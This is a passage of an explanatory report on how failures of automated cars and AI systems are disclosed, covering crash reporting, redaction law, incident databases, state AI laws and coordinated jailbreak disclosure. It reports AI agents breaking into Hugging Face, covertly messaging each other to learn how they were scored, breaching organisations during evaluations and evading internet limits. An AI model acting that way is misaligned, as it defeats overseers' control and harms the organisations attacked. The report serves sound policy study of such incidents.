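| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |

NHTSA's argument for the longer deadline is persuasive. It had found that it often didn't follow up on reports for several days, and that companies usually contacted it directly after a serious crash. The change in scope makes the data harder for researchers to interpret, because a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could mean only that fewer crashes qualify.

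Mondaq reported that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. In 2026 the agency asked to extend the reporting programme for three years. It received 14 comments, most of them in favour, and decided to keep the order unchanged.

The crash reports are no better than disengagements were for ranking companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company also can't report crashes it doesn't know about. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 serious crashes with driver assistance switched on. The first receives data from its cars automatically and learns of 95, while the second relies on customers' complaints and learns of 30. The first will appear about three times as dangerous because it monitors its cars better.

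The order has had at least one traceable effect. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system after receiving four reports of crashes in poor visibility. The reports gave the regulator a pattern to investigate, but this example doesn't show how many later crashes the investigation prevented.

### Waymo's lawsuit and Tesla's redactions

In January 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of the company's permit application. Someone had requested the documents under the state's public records law and objected to the redactions. The disputed material included how Waymo responded to emergencies, how its cars handled steep hills and tight curves, and its analysis of some crashes. Waymo argued that these details were trade secrets that competitors could use. The DMV did not oppose the suit, and in February a Sacramento court ruled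 for Waymo.

Waymo had a plausible case for keeping parts of this secret. A rival could save months of work by reading how a company had solved a problem with driving on hills. From a list of crashes, however, residents can learn what has happened on their streets, while a competitor learns little beyond what to test. One document can contain both kinds of information, so the regulator has to decide passage by passage what to publish.

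Under the federal order, a company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of its driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems that redacted every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Readers could see that a Tesla had crashed and some of the circumstances, but not how the crash happened.

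Tesla has since released all 17 crash narratives. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though it found some of the incidents concerning. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that at least two of the crashes, both in Austin, apparently occurred while a remote operator was driving. By withholding the narratives, Tesla had therefore hidden facts that would have helped its reputation, along with some that would not. It had also hidden a weakness in remote driving from other companies that use remote operators.

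Tesla continued to claim confidentiality over crash material after the release. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter dated 9 March, Tesla asked NHTSA to protect marked documents about eight incidents the agency had inquired about. A company can publish a short account of a crash and still withhold the technical records behind it.

### What the AI Incident Database collects

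The best-known public collection of incident reports about AI systems in general is the AI Incident Database, a website that opened in 2020. It records events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event under one number. Researchers can use it to look for similar failures at different companies, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice.

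The AI Incident Database is limited mainly by its dependence on published accounts. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gets reports from the people who made or saw the mistake, and many of those reports would otherwise have remained private. The AI Incident Database mostly organises what journalists have already found. It has more entries about famous products than obscure ones, and few about the near misses that a developer's own staff notice and correct. Its entries also rarely include the logs an engineer would need to reproduce a failure.

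There is little public evidence that developers have changed their systems because of the database. They may consult it when designing tests, but they would have no particular reason to announce it. The database has made incidents easier to find and compare, which helps researchers whether or not developers read it.

### Four disclosures in 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested whether developers would report serious failures of their own systems. The table lists the first known disclosure of each, which may have been made to a government before the public was told.

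| Incident | When it happened | First disclosure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack |
| An incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | June | September | The Australian government was told |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
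| Google's incident | May | September | Google confirmed it after a press report |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates that discovery to 20 July. The other three incidents took months to become public. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but in the one disclosed fastest, the victim noticed the attack and was free to announce it. A US company whose automated car hits a cyclist has five days to tell NHTSA, and a pilot who wants the waiver has ten days to write to NASA. Whether AI developers have any comparable duty depends on the law where they operate.

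OpenAI's report and METR's investigation, published together on 26 August, gave outsiders much more to learn from than the first announcement. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Even without knowing how the agents broke in, another developer can use these findings to check whether its own agents can communicate and whether anybody would notice if they did.

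Anthropic made its announcement two weeks after Hugging Face and disclosed a fourth incident in September. One company's disclosure may have encouraged another to search its records, but the timing doesn't prove it.

The August reports also did not prevent another failure at OpenAI itself. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another of the company's agents got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI had stopped the affected run and published an account by 25 September, much faster than most of the earlier disclosures. The speed may mean that the company had become better at noticing such failures or more willing to admit them, but it is not evidence that the failures had become rarer.

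### What companies pay for reporting

The paperwork is cheap. NHTSA estimates that its crash reports take companies a total of 19,208 hours a year and cost about $2.4 million in labour, an average of roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to report.

Companies worry more about investigations and lawsuits. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Hugging Face had announced the attack itself, so OpenAI could not have avoided scrutiny for long by keeping quiet.

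Incomplete reporting can harm a company more than the incident itself would have. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. The crash would have been investigated anyway, but a full report would have spared Cruise the penalties for misleading the regulator.

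Copycats are a real risk, but the risk varies between reports. In July 2023 activists in San Francisco posted videos showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a robotaxi, and encouraged others to try it. Anybody with a cone could do so at once, while the companies had to change their cars or send staff to remove the cones. A report that agents had communicated when they should not have is much less useful to an imitator.

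A company that reports voluntarily may also lose business for the sake of benefits that go mostly to others. Suppose the fraud company would lose £300,000 of business by announcing its small-payment gap. Ten rival products have the same gap, and the warning would save each rival's customers £50,000, or £500,000 in total. That is £200,000 more than the company would lose, but none of the savings would go to the company.

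ASRS solves this problem by removing the reporter's name. The fraud company can't fully do that, because its customers need to know which product to watch. The crash order instead makes every company report. If all eleven fraud vendors had to publish the gap, a bank would have less reason to leave one for another, and the first to disclose it would lose less business. But a duty to report can discourage companies from looking for faults, so a regulator would need to require the testing as well as the report.

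## What does the law let an AI developer withhold?

The laws that require AI developers to disclose failures apply mainly to a few very large companies, and the American ones mostly cover catastrophes. The three state laws described here don't cover the company that sells banks a fraud-detection model. The European Union's AI Act exempts fraud detection from the strict rules it sets for credit scoring. Such a company can lawfully keep most weaknesses secret, provided its silence doesn't mislead anyone.

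### What the largest developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines them as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

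A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its tests for these risks and their results, which it can put in the system card.

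A developer could therefore know that its chatbot often gives wrong medical advice and leave this out of every document that SB 53 requires.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as WTTW reports in *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The main difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

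The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do, though some open-source models are exempt. Of all the duties covered here, this comes closest to requiring disclosure of ordinary weaknesses, but the public doesn't receive the documentation, and providers can still protect their trade secrets. Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties, and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

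A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 |
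| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, for models developed or used in New York | Same as California | All providers of general-purpose models; more duties for systemic risk |
| What they publish | Risk framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk tests | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of risk framework and reports where needed |
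| What goes only to an authority | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; under the Code, full risk framework and reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
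| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Under the Code, protecting safeguards or sensitive commercial information |

### Who sees the unredacted version

The three state laws have nearly identical redaction clauses. A developer decides what it needs to remove. It must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the final version of New York's law has these terms.

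California does not expressly give its Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, a right to read the missing passages. The attorney general could presumably demand them in a lawsuit.

Illinois gives full access to the auditor instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The law still exempts the full report from freedom-of-information requests in case officials obtain it.

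The EU's Code is stricter on this point. Its signatories give their risk reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, without redactions except those required by national security law.

Anthropic published its 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with passages removed, and METR reviewed the redactions. Anthropic arranged that review voluntarily, as SB 53 doesn't require one. It is unclear whether Anthropic was relying on SB 53 when it made the cuts, since developers also redact documents that no law makes them publish. The state clauses cover only what a developer itself publishes to comply with the law, so they don't apply to the redactions in METR's own October report on Anthropic.

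### Would the Hugging Face attack have been reportable?

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which all three states define the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), death or injury from a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't seem to fit any of these.

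The fourth kind can apply even if no one is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged on an unauthorised board might qualify, and the exclusion might not apply because the evaluation was testing their hacking skills rather than trying to provoke deception. But a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that using the board isn't necessarily deception, or that the attack did not show a greater catastrophic risk.

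If the attack did qualify, OpenAI, which discovered it on 20 July, would have had until 4 August to tell California. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 23 July. California exempts such reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

### Can a weakness be a trade secret?

American law generally protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Knowledge of a failure can qualify. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process won't work. A competitor who learned this could skip the research. If the fraud company's engineers had tried five ways to close the small-payment gap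 and none had worked, their records might be a trade secret for the same reason.

Losing sales because customers learn that a product is bad is different from losing a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government owed a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing its safety data. The Court accepted that trade secrets in such data could be property. But it added in a footnote that if the data revealed harmful side effects and sales fell, the government would not have taken a trade secret, because the company would have lost money from customers valuing the pesticide less rather than from losing an advantage over its competitors.

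The case was about constitutional rights, and a court might read "trade secrets" in SB 53 differently, but the Court's distinction still helps in thinking about the fraud company. Details of the engineers' failed repairs would save a rival work, while disclosing that the model misses 70 in 100 small payments would mainly put off customers. A company needs a better reason than lost sales to redact the miss rate.

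Trade-secret law also doesn't stop people from finding a weakness for themselves. The federal statute expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it). A scientist who found the small-payment gap through an ordinary account would not have stolen a trade secret, though they might have violated the product's terms of service.

### When silence is misleading

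US consumer law sometimes requires a company to warn people about a fault. International Harvester had known for years that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel when a driver opened the fuel cap, and at least one person died. In 1984 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled that the company had not deceived buyers by staying silent, because it had made no claim that was misleading without the warning. But it found the failure to warn unfair, because the injuries were serious and users couldn't reasonably have avoided them. The same reasoning could apply to an AI product with a known, dangerous weakness.

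Official action over AI products has more often concerned what companies claimed than what they withheld. In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. According to the complaint, one scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Two months earlier, Texas had settled with Pieces Technologies over its claims about how rarely its hospital software fabricated information. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell customers about harmful uses it knew or should have known about.

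Securities law draws a similar line. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main federal anti-fraud rule over a "pure omission", where a company simply says nothing on a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. If the fraud company told investors that its model caught 95 in 100 fraudulent payments, while knowing that most new customers faced far more small ones than its test did, that might be a half-truth. (The rules are stricter for documents that a company files when it first sells shares to the public, where leaving out a required fact can itself create liability.)

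A company that publishes no figure avoids this risk, so the law can give a cautious company a reason to say less. SB 53 partly corrects this for the largest developers by requiring them to publish test results and forbidding materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban still applies when a developer redacts information, so one that published a reassuring summary and redacted the result contradicting it could break the law, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

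### When staff can speak despite a confidentiality agreement

SB 53 overrides some of the contracts that keep staff silent. A frontier developer can't make or enforce an agreement that stops a "covered employee" from reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. This protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

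If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them without the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Outside testers under contract aren't employees, so it doesn't cover them, and it gives even covered employees no right to tell a newspaper. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations to the government.

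Illinois protects the same group and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the reporting employee monthly updates. California's SB 53 contains the same requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois provision as an improvement on California's law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labour law protects people, including some individual contractors, who report a substantial danger to public safety.

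Federal law fills some of the gaps. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone, including a contractor, who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's permission. The SEC imposed the fine even though it knew of no case in which KBR had used the promise to silence someone.

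The EU's whistleblower directive goes further. It covers contractors as well as employees, and no agreement can waive its protections. It also protects people who go public if they first reported the breach and the authorities took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

### Telling an authority but not the public

In a finding that AGORA reproduces, California's legislature said it made the reports confidential because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality lets the authority learn about a weakness without revealing it to attackers.

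The exposure model shows how large the benefit could be. The table extends the earlier example, in which public pressure cut the repair time from a year to three months, and uses a rediscovery rate of 1 a year.

| What the developer does | Time to fix | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 1 year | 134 days |
| Publishes | 3 months | 91 days |
| Tells an authority that presses for a fix | 3 months | 11 days |
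| Tells an authority that does nothing | 1 year | 134 days |

Confidential reporting works far better than secrecy or public disclosure if the authority is as effective as public pressure at getting weaknesses fixed, but it achieves no more than secrecy if the authority does nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each incident report and may pass it to other parts of government, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let the office order a repair. The law also doesn't set up a procedure for warning other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

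The main objection is that the public can't tell an effective authority from an idle one. Starting in January 2027, California must publish an annual report on the incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. An incident from early January could take almost a year to appear. Because so few companies are covered, officials may also have to leave out nearly everything useful to avoid identifying them. NASA doesn't have this problem because it receives thousands of aviation reports a month. A regulator can also hold the relevant data for years without acting on them, as happened with the records of near misses at Reagan National Airport.

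The rules can be secret too. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a White House meeting with the leading AI companies about federal oversight of frontier models. When rules are secret, the public can't judge whether officials are applying them properly.

Nobody outside the company can easily check its redactions either, and the penalties may be too small to deter unjustified ones. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Suppose an unjustified redaction would protect $10 million in sales and the attorney general has a 10% chance of discovering it. The expected penalty would be at most $100,000. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeated violations. The EU can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,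 whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* accepts that instructions for exploiting a weakness should stay secret but objects to secrecy that protects companies from embarrassment. It suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold, while the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement stay on record. This would deal with the developer's conflict of interest, though the public would still have to trust the reviewer.

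### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the federal government's best-known AI agreement of 2026, provides for even less disclosure. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document with four layers of controls.

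The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it independently. An independent board committee will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

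None of the four layers requires a company to publish a finding or send one to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore report good audit results to their boards after very different examinations.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. Their board committees aim to meet by then to review compliance. The companies also agreed to announce by 31 December how they will put the controls in place, but they can do that without revealing any weakness the controls find.

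## Can a weakness be shown to some people and kept from others?

Telling an authority but not the public is only one way to share a weakness selectively. To compare the alternatives, it helps to ask whether each one stops adversaries from preparing, whether outsiders can check the developer's claims, and who can block publication.

### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure usually has five steps:

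1. **Report.** The finder privately sends the developer a description of the weakness and the inputs that reproduce it.
2. **Triage.** The developer reproduces the failure and decides how urgent it is.
3. **Fix.** The developer repairs the system, and ideally the finder tests the repair.
4. **Deadline.** A fixed period runs from the day of the report. When it ends, the finder may publish even if there is no fix.
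5. **Publication.** The finder and the developer describe the weakness publicly, preferably after users have installed the fix.

In software, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University normally gives developers 45 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives them 90. If the fix arrives in time, Project Zero usually waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it.

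Without a deadline, a developer can leave a report under review indefinitely. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A deadline uses the threat of publication to press the developer for a fix while attackers still don't know about the weakness. But it works only if the developer believes the finder will keep to it. Suppose a fix takes four months, the deadline is three, and attackers would rediscover the weakness at a rate of once a year. Under the exposure model, publishing on time leads to about 41 days of exposure, and waiting for the fix leads to about 18. So the finder has a good reason to grant an extension, and a developer who expects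 one has less reason to hurry. Project Zero compromises by allowing a grace period of up to 14 days when a fix is nearly ready.

Publishing a flaw also gives attackers a chance to exploit it before users install the fix. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports that the median time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to the security company VulnCheck. In the same period, attackers exploited about 23% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data on or before the day of disclosure, so keeping those flaws secret until the planned date did not prevent attacks.

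AI companies' bounty programmes often set no deadline after which participants may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's rules for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which forbid participants to disclose even "resolved" weaknesses without the company's consent, so the company can block publication permanently. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is closer to the way software weaknesses are disclosed. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

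Some weaknesses have no fix, and Musser and colleagues expected developers to leave systems online with flaws they knew about. In those cases the deadline should be for a warning and a workaround, because a repair may never come.

### When one weakness affects many models

In the conference talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre says that people who find an AI flaw tend to tell nobody, email one company or post it on social media. If the flaw is a jailbreak that works on five companies' models, an email to one company leaves the other four exposed, while a public post reaches attackers at the same time as the companies.

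The coordination centre that Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed would instead send each report to everyone it affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes how such a centre could do this with subscriptions. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency might subscribe to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

Part of this system now exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting schemes and found that they asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The paper's own tool, also called FLARE-AI, turns one form into a standard report that the finder can send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. At its launch in July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better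 Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

A weakness can be reported to CERT/CC, among other recipients, and no single developer can then suppress the finding. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and can give the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

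Each additional recipient makes the embargo harder to keep. The companies also finish their repairs at different times, and an attacker can sometimes work out a flaw by studying the first company's fix. A common release date helps, but it makes everyone wait for the slowest company. Developers of open-weight models, which users download and run themselves, can't repair the copies already in use.

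A coordination centre also needs enough staff. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said AI-assisted discovery was already adding to the work of checking and fixing software flaws. If a centre took three months to read a report, even a 90-day deadline would expire before the centre passed the report on.

### Sharing among developers

Developers can also warn each other without planning to tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, these companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about exploitable weaknesses, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about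 jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards and designing tests. A company could check its own model for a weakness found in a rival's, but the list doesn't include advertising the rival's failure. This should make companies more willing to share failure data that a competitor could otherwise use against them.

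Little is known about how much the companies share. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and in May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives the number of weaknesses shared or how long members took to fix them. An online forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether or how the Forum enforces it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on the agreement's use, which the Forum could publish without describing any jailbreaks.

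The arrangement keeps weaknesses secret from most adversaries, but also from xAI, Chinese developers, smaller companies, independent researchers and customers. The Forum has said it plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. The fraud company would still be excluded, because the agreement covers only the most serious risks from the most advanced models.

The Forum warns that companies would share less if this kind of sharing triggered a legal duty to report. That is probably true, and it is also convenient for the companies. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets them share, and on when the government might have to publish information they provide voluntarily (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

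A broader scheme is still a proposal. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that in August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations published draft principles for confidentially reporting AI security incidents and near misses. The scheme would notify affected organisations, and no single company would control its findings.

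### Depositing the full record

A developer can also give its complete failure data to a government institute or an auditor and agree on a date or event for releasing it. Software buyers use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a neutral company holds a program's source code and gives it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt.

The deposit is most useful if the recipient tests it. An auditor could pick 30 records at random and run their inputs through the model again. If the developer had falsified one record in ten, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false record (1 − 0.9^30). The auditor could then publish the number and severity of the weaknesses and whether the tests matched the records, but keep the inputs secret.

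Sampling the records can't reveal a weakness that the developer left out, so the recipient also needs access to the model to look for unrecorded weaknesses. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order calls for a system through which companies would submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

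The public has to trust the recipient, so the recipient should be independent of the developer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". An archive of working attacks from several developers would also be an attractive target for thieves. If the developer can veto release, the deposit keeps the evidence from being lost but doesn't help get it published.

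### Publishing the rate and the kind

A developer can publish how often its system fails, on what kind of task and with what consequences, without publishing the inputs. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that works this way. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily they can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. The Frontier Model Forum later proposed a similar scale for all developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

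A shared scale of jailbreak severity would help governments respond proportionately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, and that officials and developers had no agreed way at the time to describe how serious a jailbreak was.

However, under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a company can get a lower score by requiring silence. Readers should look at the separate score for what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, which doesn't depend on who knows about it.

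Outsiders can't check a published rate unless they can run their own test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) takes this approach, estimating what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models under identical conditions. A bank could likewise test the fraud model on its own past small payments, without needing the company's examples.

### Releasing the logs later

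Logs become much less useful to adversaries once a match is over or a developer has fixed the weakness, but they remain useful to scientists. The developer should choose the release date in advance. Otherwise it can delay the release until interest has faded, as IBM did with Deep Blue's logs.

Setting a date to release the logs isn't enough, because a new version of a system can inherit the old one's weaknesses. When the date arrives, the developer could test its current model on the logged failures, publish those that no longer occur and set a new review date for the rest. Somebody else should hold a copy of the logs so that the developer can't delete the worst entries before publication.

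### Publishing a fingerprint of the failure list

Cryptography offers another way to stop a developer from altering its records. In a cryptographic commitment, the developer publishes a short code calculated from its failure list and reveals the list itself later. It works like this:

1. The developer writes its list of weaknesses in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
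3. It publishes the code, which serves as the file's fingerprint, in a dated public record that it can't edit.
4. On the agreed date it publishes the file, including the random number. Anyone can run the same function and see whether the fingerprints match.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If the file contained only the words "small payments missed" and a whole-number percentage, a thief who suspected the wording could try all 101 possible files in an instant.

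A developer that wants to reveal its weaknesses one at a time can publish a separate fingerprint for each. Anyone could then count the fingerprints to learn how many weaknesses it had listed, unless it also published fingerprints of dummy files.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed by the recorded date and that nobody has changed it since. IBM could have published one for Deep Blue's stored openings before the 1997 match. That would have settled the question of when the disputed knight sacrifice was added, without showing Kasparov any of the moves.

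The fingerprint doesn't prove that the list was accurate or complete. A dishonest developer could publish fingerprints of three different lists and later reveal only the most flattering, so a regulator would need to keep a register with one numbered entry per model. The developer could also refuse to reveal the list at all, so someone else would need to hold a copy.

Weaknesses that outsiders find independently give a rough check on whether a developer's list is complete. Suppose the list has eight weaknesses, and outsiders had already found six on their own, four of which are on the list. The list covers two-thirds of what the outsiders found, and if it also covers two-thirds of all the weaknesses, there are about 12 in total (8 ÷ ⅔) and four are missing from it. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. Outsiders also can't tell from this calculation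 whether the developer hid the missing weaknesses or never noticed them.

### Fair terms for a contest

In a contest, the aim is usually to let both sides prepare equally. Before the match, a neutral organiser could take a copy of the program, publish its fingerprint and give the opponent a set of recent games by that version. Kasparov asked IBM for something similar in 1997. The organiser would keep the logs during the match and publish them on a fixed date afterwards.

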